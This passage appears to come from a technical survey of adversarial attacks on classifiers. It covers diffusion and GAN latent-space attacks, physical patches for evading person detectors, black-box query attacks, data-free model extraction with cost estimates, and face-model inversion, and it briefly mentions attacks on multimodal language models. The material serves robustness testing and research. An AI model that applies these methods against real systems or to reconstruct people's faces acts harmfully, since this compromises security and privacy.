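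These rules remove some impossible flows but do not prove that the remaining ones are possible. A flow of ten packets with a mean size of 100 bytes must total 1,000 bytes, yet a record with a total of 1,500 would pass all these checks. Even a valid set of packets may no longer carry out the attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) notes that researchers had not tested whether traffic altered by existing attacks on real packets still caused harm.

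Ignoring the rules for network data can severely inflate an attack's measured effect. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that up to 80.3% of the adversarial examples from standard attacks broke these rules. Enforcing them cut the measured severity of most attacks by 52.49% to 99.84%. Some newer generators, such as the diffusion-based *NetDiffuser* (2026), build the rules into generation. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri et al. (2026) changed flow features without checking them against network protocols. They report the outcome as a weakness of the model and do not claim that an attacker could send the traffic.

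## Searching inside an image generator for inputs that fool the target

An ordinary image generator learns only to produce convincing images, whereas a perturbation generator has to learn to fool the target. The target will still misclassify some of the ordinary generator's images, and an attacker can search for those. The search does not need an original photograph or have to stay within a small perturbation budget. However, an image made from scratch may really belong to the class the target assigns to it, in which case the target has made no error.

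### Codes instead of pixels

Write $G(z)$ for the image that a generator $G$ makes from a latent code $z$. PGD searches over pixel values, while a latent-space attack searches over codes:

$$\max_{z}\; L(f(G(z)),\,y)$$

Every candidate comes out of the generator, so it looks about as plausible as the generator's other images. An attacker with the target's gradients can backpropagate through the target to the image, and then through the generator to the code:

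$$\nabla_z L = J_G(z)^{\top}\,\nabla_x L$$

$J_G(z)$ describes how each pixel changes with each number in the code.

The two-feature classifier with the score $s = 3x_1-2x_2-0.5$ illustrates the effect of this search. Suppose all realistic inputs lie on the line $x_2 = x_1-0.1$, and the generator is $G(z) = (z,\ z-0.1)$. The input $(0.6,\ 0.5)$ has the code 0.6, and the score along the line is $z-0.3$. To flip the answer, the attacker must lower $z$ below 0.3, which changes both features by more than 0.3. FGSM needs to change each feature by just over 0.06, but the result is near $(0.54,\ 0.56)$, which is off the line and therefore unrealistic. The latent search keeps the input realistic but changes each feature about five times as much, so "yes" may no longer be the correct answer.

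### Starting from a real image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, looked for the closest realistic image on which the target changes its prediction. They trained a GAN and then an inverter $I$, a network that estimates the code of a given image. For images, the inverter's training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\|G(I(x))-x\| + \mathbb{E}_z\|z-I(G(z))\|$$

The first term is small when encoding and regenerating an image gives back the same image. The second is small when the inverter recovers the code behind a generated image. The attack then solves

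$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad\text{such that}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x)$$

and submits $G(z^*)$. The search samples random codes at growing distances from $I(x)$ and uses only the target's answers, so it works on models that have no gradients.

Zhao and colleagues attacked two digit classifiers: a random forest with 90.45% test accuracy and the neural network LeNet, with 98.71%. On average, the nearest adversarial code was 1.24 away for the forest and 1.61 away for LeNet. The average distance also rose with test accuracy across 80 other classifiers. Zhao and colleagues suggest using this distance to assess classifiers without labelled data. However, the distance correlates with accuracy on ordinary images, which is different from resistance to attack. It also depends on the generator, so a tester can compare two targets only if the same generator is used for both.

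In a small pilot study, people said that 88% of the images made to fool the random forest looked handwritten, compared with 71% of those made to fool LeNet. LeNet was the more accurate classifier, so the search had to go further to fool it, and the resulting images looked less natural. Participants were not asked which digit they saw.

The attack's definition has the same gap, because it requires only that the prediction change. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes to the code leave the true class unchanged, but some of their examples put this in doubt. To make a building classifier change its prediction from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and, in one case, turned a tree into a tower.

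They ran the same search on sentences, using a text generator. One target classified statements by whether they followed from the sentence "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", contradicted it, or were neutral. For "The man is walking his dog", the correct answer was "contradiction". The search changed the statement to "A man is winning a race", and the target answered "neutral". That answer is arguably right, since the statement could refer to a different man.

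### Images from scratch, labelled by people

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the source image and had people check the results. They used a class-conditional GAN, which takes a class label along with the code. An auxiliary classifier $c$, trained with the GAN, recognises the classes. If the attacker wants an image of a 3 that the target reads as an 8, the source class $y_s$ is 3 and the wrong class $y_t$ is 8. Gradient descent on the code minimises

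$$-\log f(y_t\mid x) \;+\; a\,\operatorname{mean}_i\big[\max(0,\ |z_i-z^0_i|-r)\big] \;-\; b\,\log c(y_s\mid x)$$

Here $x = G(z,y_s)$ is the generated image, and $a$ and $b$ are weights. The first term falls as the target becomes more confident that the image is an 8. The second penalises codes that move far from a random starting code $z^0$, since the search might otherwise keep arriving at the same image. The value $r$ limits how much each number in the code can change, but there is no limit on how much the pixels can change. The third term keeps the auxiliary classifier confident that the image is a 3. *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that the auxiliary classifier's agreement does not guarantee that a person would find the image realistic.

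Five online workers therefore labelled each image or marked it as not a valid digit, and the majority decided its true class. On ordinary MNIST digits, the majority was right 99.6% of the time.

Two of the targets had certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation within a given budget can change some of the classifier's predictions. For a budget of 0.1, the proofs showed that such attacks could succeed at most 35.0% of the time on one classifier and 5.8% on the other. Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images per digit that each classifier got wrong, and the workers confirmed the intended digit in 86.6% of cases for the first classifier and 88.8% for the second. These results don't contradict the proofs, which cover only small changes to existing images.

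The classifiers misread all of these images, so a tester without human labels would have reported a 100% attack success rate. Human labels lowered that rate most for the digit 1. Workers confirmed only 48.3% of the intended 1s made against the first classifier and 57.3% against the second.

The attack also did well against classifiers trained to resist PGD. The latent search's success rates include only images whose class the workers confirmed.

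| Data | PGD | Latent search | Latent search with added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN, photographed house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, faces labelled by gender | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

The columns measure different tasks. PGD had a small pixel budget but could aim for any wrong label, while the latent search had no pixel budget but had to reach a chosen label. The attack in the last column combines both methods by adding a small trainable perturbation to the generated image.

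Song and colleagues also raised PGD's budget on the certified classifiers until its success rate was close to that of the latent search. Workers then saw an adversarial image beside a real one and had to say which was adversarial. They were right 92.9% of the time for PGD and 76.8% for the latent search on one classifier, and 87.6% and 78.2% on the other. The generated digits were therefore harder to spot than PGD's, but workers still identified them much more often than the 50% expected from guessing.

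Human labelling is a good way to check whether an image's class has changed, but it works only where people can judge the class. Song and colleagues chose digits and faces for this reason. Labelling thousands of photographs of similar dog breeds would be slower and less reliable. Several diffusion-based attacks instead anchor the search to a source image whose class is already known.

### Where the attack enters a diffusion model

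A diffusion model learns from images with known amounts of noise added. At step $t$ the noisy image is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n$$

where $x_0$ is the clean image, $n$ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls towards zero as the noise increases. The network learns to estimate $n$ from $x_t$. If $\bar\alpha_t = 0.64$, a pixel value of 0.5 with a noise value of 1.0 becomes $0.8\times0.5+0.6\times1.0 = 1.0$. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, its estimate of the clean pixel is $(1.0-0.54)/0.8 = 0.575$.

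The model makes a new estimate at each denoising step, and an attacker can intervene after every one. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, used a diffusion model conditioned on the true class $y$ and moved each partly denoised image in the direction that makes the target favour a wrong class $y_a$:

$$u' = u + s\,\sigma_t^2\,\nabla_u \log p_f(y_a\mid u)$$

Here $u$ is the partly denoised image, $u'$ is the altered image, $\sigma_t$ is the noise level at that step, and $p_f$ is the probability the target assigns to a class. The guidance scale $s$ sets the attack's strength. For example, the diffusion model keeps steering the image towards a mushroom, while the added term makes the target more likely to give it another label. AdvDiff also computes the target's gradient on the finished image, adds it to the starting noise and generates the image again. On ImageNet, a large collection of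 photographs, it repeated this five times.

AdvDiff needs no new training because it leaves both the diffusion model and the target unchanged. It fooled ResNet-50, a photograph classifier, on 99.8% of attempts. Its images fooled other classifiers much less often, with success rates of 20.5% on ResNet-152, 14.9% on Inception-v3 and 17.8% on the transformer ViT-B. An untargeted version, which accepts any wrong label, raised these rates to 52.0%, 42.7% and 36.0%, but its images were less realistic.

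Dai and colleagues argue that diffusion suits this attack better than a GAN does, because a small change to a GAN's code can alter the whole image, and a search may end at an image of the wrong class, which they call a flipped label. Their evidence, from automatic scores of image quality, is mixed. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the features of two sets of images and is lower when the sets are more alike. It rose by about a third both for AdvDiff, from 12.3 to 16.2, and for Song and colleagues' search applied to BigGAN, a large image generator, from 19.3 to 25.4. Another score, precision, fell less for AdvDiff, from 0.94 to 0.90, than for the BigGAN search, from 0.95 to 0.81. No one labelled the images, so the true success rate could be at most 99.8%.

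### The guidance scale and what people see

Early in denoising, the image is mostly noise, so a classifier trained on clean photographs gives unreliable gradients. Dai and colleagues found that guidance had little effect at that stage. ScoreAG, an attack introduced in *Assessing Robustness via Score-Based Adversarial Image Generation* (Kollovieh, Gosch and colleagues, 2024), gives the target the generator's current estimate of the clean image instead of the noisy image. In the pixel example, the target would receive 0.575 rather than 1.0. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) combines guidance at each step with a second signal from the finished image.

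ScoreAG's synthesis mode creates images from scratch. Raising its guidance scale fools the target more often but eventually makes the images less realistic. At a scale of 0, the target, a CIFAR-10 classifier, was about as accurate on the generated images as on real ones. A scale of 0.125 cut its accuracy substantially while FID stayed low. The images stayed coherent up to about 0.5. At 1.0, the classifier did worse than random guessing, but the images were visibly degraded.

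Some images lost their intended class even though FID was low. Sixty people labelled 50 images generated at a scale of 0.125, all of which the classifier had got wrong. The majority recognised the intended class in 70% of them, compared with 94% of images generated without guidance. Part of this drop may come from keeping only images the classifier got wrong, which also favours those in which the generator drew the wrong thing.

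### Anchoring the search to a photograph

ScoreAG's transformation mode starts from a real image $x^*$ and adds a second guidance term:

$$\nabla\log p(x_t) \;+\; s_x\,\nabla\log p(x^*\mid x_t) \;+\; s_y\,\nabla\log p(f(\hat x_0)=\tilde y\mid x_t)$$

The first term makes the result a realistic image of the true class. The second pulls the estimated clean image $\hat x_0$ towards the source image, and the third pulls the target's prediction towards the wrong label $\tilde y$. On CIFAR-10, raising $s_x$ from 16 to 64 with $s_y$ at 48 cut the median $\ell_2$ change from 1.12 to 0.43. The attack stayed almost as effective, with the classifier's accuracy under attack rising only from 0.10% to 0.34%.

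Anchoring also preserved the class much better. People recognised the original class in 94% of the transformed images, while the classifier got only 2% right. The changes in these images averaged 0.68 under the $\ell_2$ norm, but Kollovieh and colleagues give a median of 1.12 elsewhere for the same settings, so participants may have seen milder changes than the attack usually makes.

ScoreAG and a strong form of PGD both reduced the accuracy of undefended classifiers to zero. Four CIFAR-10 classifiers trained to resist attack kept between 68% and 72% accuracy under PGD, which was limited to pixel changes of 8/255, but only between 39% and 48% under ScoreAG, which had no such limit. In one ImageNet example, ScoreAG removed a small fish from beside a tiger shark, and the classifier's output changed to hammerhead. The largest pixel change was 188/255, but the picture still showed a tiger shark.

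DiffAttack, described by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, adds only part of the noise to the source image. It runs a 20-step denoising process backwards for five steps, which gives a latent that still holds the image's layout. Thirty rounds of gradient descent then change this latent so that the denoised image fools a surrogate model. Two further terms in the loss use the diffusion model's attention maps. The first uses a map of which parts of the image the model connects with the object's name, and is meant to spread that connection evenly across the picture. The second uses a map of the layout and is meant to preserve it.

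The number of steps run backwards strongly affected the FID, which was 97.9 with ten steps and 66.7 with five, compared with 57.8 for the unaltered photographs. Adding the term that spreads the attention had much less effect, lowering the average accuracy of the other classifiers from 66.5% to 65.4%.

Chen and colleagues report the accuracy that classifiers keep under attack, so lower figures mean a stronger attack. With VGG-19 as the surrogate, DiffAttack reduced the average accuracy of ten other classifiers to 38.2%, compared with 49.0% for the best pixel-based attack. DiffAttack beat all five pixel-based attacks with four of six surrogates but did worse than the best of them with Inception-v3 and ConvNeXt. It was also weaker on the surrogates themselves, which kept between 1.8% and 13.9% accuracy, while most of the pixel-based attacks left almost none.

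### The Latent Transfer Attack and its soft budget

Stable Diffusion, the image generator that DiffAttack uses, includes an autoencoder that compresses an image into a latent and decodes the latent back into an image. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches this latent directly and skips the denoising. The attack encodes a photograph and changes the latent over 150 gradient steps to raise a surrogate model's loss. At each step it averages the loss over four random resizings and crops, so that the resulting image still works after ordinary preprocessing. Every ten steps it smooths the change to the latent.

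The attack, built on ResNet-50, succeeded on an average of 89.9% of attempts across nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself, compared with 83.4% for the best competing attack. The gain was largest on transformers, where the average rose from 72.8% to 86.5%. Shaar and colleagues attribute this to the decoder, which turns changes in the latent into smooth patterns across the image. Different classifiers may respond more similarly to such patterns than to fine noise.

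Part of the attack's advantage may come from making larger changes than its competitors. The stated budget is 16/255, but the attack only penalizes larger changes, and the published image-quality figures show that many exceeded the budget. The peak signal-to-noise ratio cannot fall below 24.05 decibels if every pixel stays within 16/255, but it averaged 22.26 with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, which corresponds to a typical change of about 20/255. With VGG-16, the surrogate with the highest success rate (98.4%), it averaged 18.75, or about 29/255. All the competing pixel-based attacks averaged more than 24.05. The penalty barely limits the attack, since changing the stated budget from 4/255 to 32/255 moved the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

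A tester should therefore measure the change in the decoded image instead of relying on the budget setting. The tester also needs a control with no attack, because encoding and decoding a photograph already changes it. Encoding and decoding alone produced a success rate of 10.2% and a typical pixel change of about 13/255.

People also often noticed the changes. Eight participants looked at images one at a time and said whether each was original or modified. They judged 91.5% of clean photographs to be original, compared with 57.0% of DiffAttack's images and 19.0% of the Latent Transfer Attack's. Shaar and colleagues describe the study as too small to be definitive. Participants judged only whether an image looked modified, so the study does not show whether people still recognised the object.

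### Most of these attacks still use gradients

Guo and colleagues, like much of the field, divide attacks into gradient-based and generative types. Most latent-space attacks are both, because they compute a classifier's gradient and either pass it through a generator or add it to a generator's output.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | Classifier gradient | Source image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Code near that of a real image | None | Yes |
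| Song and colleagues | Code near a random start | Target | No |
| AdvDiff | Denoising steps and starting noise | Target | No |
| ScoreAG, synthesis | Denoising steps | Target | No |
| ScoreAG, transformation | Denoising steps | Target | Yes |
| DiffAttack | Partly noised latent | Surrogate | Yes |
| Latent Transfer Attack | Autoencoder's latent | Surrogate | Yes |

An attack such as ScoreAG needs white-box access to the target, even though its output looks like an ordinary photograph. Defences that hide or distort gradients can defeat these attacks, as they do PGD, so a tester who sees a low success rate should check the gradients first.

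Recent attacks differ mainly in where the guidance comes from and how they preserve the original content. *ScoreAdv* (2025), like AdvDiff, adds the target's gradient after each denoising step. *Adversarial-Guided Diffusion for Multimodal LLM Attacks* (2025) uses guided diffusion to attack language models that accept images, and starts from a noised copy of the clean image so the result resembles the original. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes an attack that masks the most important regions of the image to preserve them.

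The survey also covers NatADiff, which tries to generate images on the border between the true class and the wrong one. According to *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026), this is meant to improve transfer. Using border images also makes the objection about changed classes harder to answer, because people may disagree about which class these images belong to. *SCOOTER* (2025) provides a standard procedure for having people evaluate unrestricted adversarial examples and applies it to DiffAttack and two other diffusion-based attacks.

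When the attacker can only query the target, a surrogate's gradient may point in the wrong direction. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* notes that generative attacks can then be weaker than attacks that learn from the target's answers. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) combines the two approaches. It uses the target's scores to choose changes to the latent, and it steers the denoising towards a competing class by comparing the diffusion model's noise estimates with and without that class. This comparison requires only the diffusion model, not a classifier gradient. Because the steering also makes the image look more like the competing class, the attacker has to check that the original object is still recognisable.

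### Patches that look like ordinary pictures

Latent-space search can also produce adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that make a model fail when they appear in a camera's view. Someone might wear one on a shirt to avoid a person detector, for example. A patch optimised pixel by pixel often looks like coloured noise, which can attract attention, while one found through latent-space search can look like a picture of a dog or a flower.

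Hu and others published the Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch in 2021. *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection* (2022) describes how the attack works, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) represents the patch as $P = G(z)$.

1. The attacker starts with a random code, and a GAN trained on ordinary images turns it into a patch.
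2. The attacker places the patch on a training image and runs the object detector.
3. The detector's gradient passes back through the patch and the generator to the code, and the attacker updates the code.
4. The attacker repeats this over many images, so that one patch works in many scenes.

*Patch of Invisibility* (2023) removes the need for gradients by using an evolution strategy, which tries many codes and moves towards those that score best. It minimises

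$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} + \lambda_{\text{tv}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{tv}} + \lambda_{\text{cls}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$$

The first term measures how well the detector still finds the object, the second penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and the third favours realistic patches.

The objection about changed classes is weak here, because a person wearing a picture of a dog is still a person. It can apply when the target gives one label to a whole image. For example, another attack, TnT, creates patches that look like flowers, and if a patch fills much of the image, "flower" may be a reasonable label.

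Guesmi, Bilasco and colleagues (2023) make a more important criticism of these patches in *AdvART*. They argue that a GAN can produce only a limited range of images, so a search restricted to those images has to give up either natural appearance or effectiveness. Their method changes the patch's pixels directly while keeping it inconspicuous. They report success rates of up to 91.19% in digital tests and up to 72% on smart cameras, and say that this beats the GAN-based method. The lower rate on cameras is a reason to test any patch on the cameras the system will use, since a digital result alone may overstate the risk. *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model and reports more natural patches with competitive results in both digital and physical tests.

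## Generated queries against a model seen only through its outputs

Most latent-space attacks need a classifier's gradients. A tester who can only send inputs to the target and read its outputs has to learn from those outputs instead. A generative model can supply the inputs, and the attack then runs as a loop:

1. The generator produces an input.
2. The attacker sends the input to the target and reads the output.
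3. The attacker uses the output to update the generator, the latent code it decodes, or a copy of the target.

AdvGAN's dynamic distillation is one version of this loop. The same loop serves attacks with quite different goals.

| Goal | The input the attacker looks for | What the outputs update |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | One that the target gets wrong | The latent code |
| Extraction | One on which the target and the copy disagree | The copy and the generator |
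| Inversion | One that the target confidently puts in a chosen class | The latent code |

### Why estimating a gradient takes so many queries

An attacker who sees scores can estimate a gradient by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score moves. The two-feature classifier with the score $3x_1-2x_2-0.5$ gives 0.30 at $(0.6,\ 0.5)$. Raising the first feature by 0.01 gives 0.33, so the slope is 3. Raising the second by 0.01 gives 0.28, so the slope is −2. The estimate takes three queries for two features. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the same method would need 150,529 queries for one gradient, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step.

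Natural evolution strategies (NES) saves queries by testing random directions instead of single pixels. The attacker draws $b$ random vectors $u_k$, queries the target at each shifted input, and averages the vectors, weighted by the loss:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{b\,\sigma}\sum_{k=1}^{b} L(f(x+\sigma u_k),\,y)\,u_k$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the shift. In a space with many dimensions, almost every random vector is nearly at right angles to the true gradient, so the average is a poor estimate. Its cosine similarity to the true gradient, which would be 1 for a perfect estimate, is at best about $\sqrt{b/(b+d)}$ for an input with $d$ values. With 20 queries and 150,528 values, this is about 0.01. Searching over 512 values instead would raise it to about 0.19. The smaller space helps only if it contains perturbations that fool the target.

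### TREMBA: a search space learned from other models

Huang and Zhang built such a space in *Black-Box Adversarial Attack with Transferable Model-based Embedding* (2019). Their attack, TREMBA, first trains an encoder and a decoder against surrogate models. The encoder compresses an image $x$ into a short code $z$, and the decoder $D$ turns the code into a perturbation $\epsilon\tanh(D(z))$, which always stays within the budget. Training minimises

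$$\max\big(F_y-\max_{j\neq y}F_j,\;-\kappa\big)$$

where $F_j$ is the surrogate's score for label $j$ on the perturbed image. The loss falls until a wrong label leads the correct one by $\kappa$. With $\kappa=5$, scores of 8 for the correct label and 6 for the best wrong one give a loss of 2, while scores of 3 and 9 give −5, the minimum. A larger $\kappa$ makes the perturbations more likely to transfer.

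The attacker then encodes the image, decodes the result and sends the perturbed image to the target. If the target still answers correctly, the attacker runs NES on the code instead of the pixels. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, points out that TREMBA therefore combines a transfer attack with a query attack.

Using four surrogate classifiers, Huang and Zhang trained TREMBA on 49,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on 1,000 others. The table gives the average number of queries needed to cause any wrong label with a perturbation budget of about 8/255.

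| Target model | NES on pixels | AutoZOOM | TREMBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 924 | 5,184 | 88 |
| ResNet-34 | 1,255 | 3,754 | 183 |
| DenseNet-121 | 1,235 | 4,567 | 172 |
| MobileNetV2 | 872 | 4,213 | 61 |

AutoZOOM also searches a small latent space, but its autoencoder was trained only to reconstruct images. Its average query counts include each failed attack as 50,000 queries, but even its successful attacks on VGG19 took about 2,400 queries, so a small space is evidently not enough by itself to keep the count low. TREMBA's decoder has learned patterns that fool classifiers, and these often work on models that weren't used to train it. When the target label was "tench", a kind of fish, the perturbations contained shapes like fish scales.

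Part of the reduction in queries comes from the surrogates rather than the generator. Another attack that used gradients from the same four surrogates needed 130 queries on VGG19, not far above TREMBA's 88, but 806 on DenseNet-121, where TREMBA needed 172. When the attacker wanted a specific wrong label, "tench", TREMBA needed 853 to 1,210 queries, compared with 10,276 to 14,418 for NES. However, the attacker has to train a new generator for each target label.

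Defended models were harder to fool. Against an ImageNet classifier trained to resist attack, TREMBA succeeded on 49.6% of images and NES on 29.7%. TREMBA's surrogate in this test was also a defended model, which a real attacker may not have.

Huang and Zhang also tested the attacks on a commercial image-labelling service, with a budget of 0.05 and a limit of 500 queries. TREMBA changed the top label on nine of ten images, using eight queries on average, while NES changed it on seven, using an average of 245. Ten images are too few to establish a success rate. Changing the top label is also a loose criterion, because a photograph can have several correct labels and the attack may only have changed which of them came first.

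### Square Attack: few queries without a generator

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) needs similarly few queries, without a generator, surrogate or gradient estimate. It first adds vertical stripes to the image, each changing the pixels by the maximum allowed amount. At every step it picks a random square, shifts each colour channel in it up or down by that same amount, and keeps the change only if it reduces the correct label's lead. The squares shrink as the search continues.

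Both papers report results on ImageNet with a budget of 0.05.

| Attack | Target model | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | VGG-16 | 100% | 31 |
| Square Attack | ResNet-50 | 100% | 73 |
| Square Attack | Inception-v3 | 99.7% | 197 |
| TREMBA | VGG19 | 100% | 8 |
| TREMBA | ResNet-34 | 100% | 27 |
| TREMBA | DenseNet-121 | 100% | 19 |
| TREMBA | MobileNetV2 | 100% | 8 |

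The targets differ, so the table does not rank TREMBA and Square Attack exactly. TREMBA probably needs fewer queries, but the difference is a few dozen per image, whereas NES needed between 640 and 850 at this budget. TREMBA averaged eight queries on VGG19, fewer than a single NES batch of 20, so most of those images must have fooled the target at the first attempt. That result therefore comes mainly from transfer. Andriushchenko and colleagues object that query counts for attacks with surrogates leave out the resources needed to train the surrogates. A tester with a few hundred images and no suitable surrogate would do better to start with Square Attack.

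The attack needs few queries because it uses hand-coded knowledge that convolutional networks respond strongly to square patches of uniform colour. When it changed scattered pixels independently, it needed 401 queries on ResNet-50 instead of 73. A learned search space is worth training only if it improves on the hand-made one.

Square Attack can also need many queries when the target is well defended. On a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, it cut accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% of the best white-box attack at the time. That test allowed 50 runs of 20,000 queries, or up to a million per image.

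### AdvFlow: harder to detect, but not always cheaper

AdvFlow (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) uses a normalizing flow, a generative model that converts an image into a code and back without losing information. The code has as many numbers as the image, so the flow does not shrink the search space. The attacker trains the flow on clean images, encodes the image under attack, and runs NES on the code. A final step clips the result to the perturbation budget, which was 8/255 in these tests.

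The closest comparison is $\mathcal{N}$Attack, which uses NES in much the same way but without a trained generative model. The table gives the average number of queries on images for which every compared attack succeeded.

| Target models | $\mathcal{N}$Attack queries | AdvFlow queries | $\mathcal{N}$Attack success | AdvFlow success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 238 | 949 | 100% | 99.4% |
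| CIFAR-10, three defended | 875–973 | 422–437 | 37–39% | 40–41% |
| ImageNet, three undefended | 396–681 | 1,239–1,516 | 95–99.6% | 88–98% |
| ImageNet, defended | 2,171 | 382 | 34.0% | 57.2% |

AdvFlow needed fewer queries than $\mathcal{N}$Attack on defended models and about two to four times as many on undefended ones. On the defended CIFAR-10 models, a simple search called SimBA needed about as many queries as AdvFlow, though it fooled the target somewhat less often.

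An untrained flow with random weights needed only 300 to 375 queries on the undefended ImageNet models, so learning what clean images look like made the attack slower on those models. Training also made the attack harder to detect. One detector of adversarial examples scored 98% at separating $\mathcal{N}$Attack's CIFAR-10 images from clean and noisy ones, where 50% is guessing. It scored 99.5% against the untrained flow and 67% against the trained one. The advantage was smaller on photographed house numbers, where one of three detectors did slightly better against AdvFlow than against $\mathcal{N}$Attack.

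### Copying a model without its data

Attackers usually extract a model by sending it images like those it was trained on and training a copy on its outputs. In *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020), Truong, Walls and colleagues tested how much the choice of images matters. Their target model classified CIFAR-10 photographs with 95.5% accuracy. Queries from CIFAR-100, a similar collection, produced a copy with 93.5% accuracy. Photographs of house numbers gave 66.6% at best, and handwritten digits 37.2%.

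An attacker with no suitable images can train a generator to make them. The generator $G$ and the copy $S$ have opposing objectives:

$$\min_{S}\,\max_{G}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,d\big(f(G(z)),\,S(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $d$ measures how much the outputs of the target $f$ and the copy differ. Training rewards the generator for images on which the outputs differ, because the copy can still learn from those. The copy then trains on the target's outputs for these images until the difference shrinks, and the generator has to find new images.

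The attacker can update the copy using only the target's outputs, but updating the generator requires the target's gradient, which the attacker has to estimate. DFME, the attack by Truong and colleagues, and *MAZE*, a concurrent one by Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), both estimate the gradient with respect to the generated image and then backpropagate through the generator. For a CIFAR-10 image, this means estimating a gradient over 3,072 values rather than over the generator's millions of weights.

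The gradient estimate can be very rough. DFME updates the copy five times for each generator update, and testing $m$ random directions takes $m+1$ queries per image, so the share of queries used to train the copy is $5/(5+m+1)$, which is 71% for one direction and 31% for ten. Reaching 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 took about 10 million queries with one direction and 20 million with ten. But the estimate does have to point the right way. When Truong and colleagues reversed it at random half the time, the copy's accuracy never passed 20%.

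For $d$, MAZE uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Its gradient shrinks as the copy approaches the target, so the generator stops improving. DFME instead adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. This change raised the CIFAR-10 copy's accuracy from 76.7% to 88.1%.

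Most services return probabilities, not logits, but an attacker can recover the logits if they average close to zero, as they did in the models tested. For example, logits of 2, 0 and −2 give probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The logarithms of these probabilities are −0.143, −2.143 and −4.143, and subtracting their mean, −2.143, gives back 2, 0 and −2. Without this correction, the copy reached only 73.2%.

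Kariyappa and colleagues report copies with 0.91 to 0.99 times the target's accuracy on four datasets. Truong and colleagues, working without the original code, could not reproduce this on CIFAR-10. Their copy had 45.6% accuracy, or 0.48 times the target's. The attack is sensitive to its settings, so a failed extraction in an assessment is weak evidence that the target is safe. A variant of MAZE that used 100 examples from the target's training set reached 0.97 to 1.0 times the target's accuracy with 2 to 24 times fewer queries.

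Later attacks avoid the gradient estimate. *MisGUIDE* (2024) describes DisGUIDE, which trains more than one copy and rewards images that make the copies disagree, as well as images that spread across the classes. The attacker holds all the copies, so it can compute their gradients exactly. Another attack, DFMS-HL, works when the target returns only labels. *Dual Student Networks for Data-Free Model Stealing* (2023) notes that DFMS-HL is not strictly data-free because it relies on a synthetic dataset of random shapes on coloured backgrounds.

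### The cost in money and time

Query counts are easier to judge when converted to cost and time, so the table assumes a price of one US dollar per 1,000 calls and a speed of ten calls per second. Both figures are illustrative, and a tester should replace them with the price and speed of the service under test.

| Attack | Calls | Cost in dollars | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA, one image, any wrong label, VGG19 | 8 | 0.01 | 1 second |
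| Square Attack, one image, any wrong label, ResNet-50 | 73 | 0.07 | 7 seconds |
| NES, one image, chosen label, VGG19 | 12,283 | 12 | 20 minutes |
| DFME, house numbers, copy at 95.2% | 2 million | 2,000 | 2.3 days |
| DFME, CIFAR-10, copy at 88.1% | 20 million | 20,000 | 23 days |
| DFME, CIFAR-10, copy at 89.9% | 30 million | 30,000 | 35 days |

With a good search method, evasion costs cents per image, while extraction costs thousands of dollars. On CIFAR-10, the last ten million calls would cost $10,000 and add 1.8 percentage points to the copy's accuracy. Random noise alone produced a house-number copy with more than 84% accuracy, which makes the house-number result less impressive than it looks.

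These counts leave out the runs needed to choose the settings, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker with no data also has no test set for comparing those runs, so the real count could be several times higher. Labelling a new collection the size of CIFAR-10, which has only 60,000 images, would cost 3,000 dollars at an assumed five cents per label, much less than the extraction. Data-free extraction makes more sense for targets whose training data is rare or private.

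### Reconstructing a class from a model

In a face-recognition model where each class is one person, an attacker using model inversion wants a picture of that person. A gradient search over raw pixels tends to end in noise that the target scores highly, which is the same weakness that adversarial examples exploit. *The Secret Revealer* (2019) therefore limits the search to images from a GAN trained on public data. In its simplest form, the attack on class $c$ is

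$$\max_{z}\;\log f(c\mid G(z))$$

The GAN supplies what all faces have in common, and the target's score steers the search towards one person.

*The Secret Revealer* proves that the more accurately a model predicts, the more vulnerable it is to inversion. It also reports that standard differential privacy gave little protection. This is plausible because differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the model, but a face-recognition model learns a person's features from many photographs.

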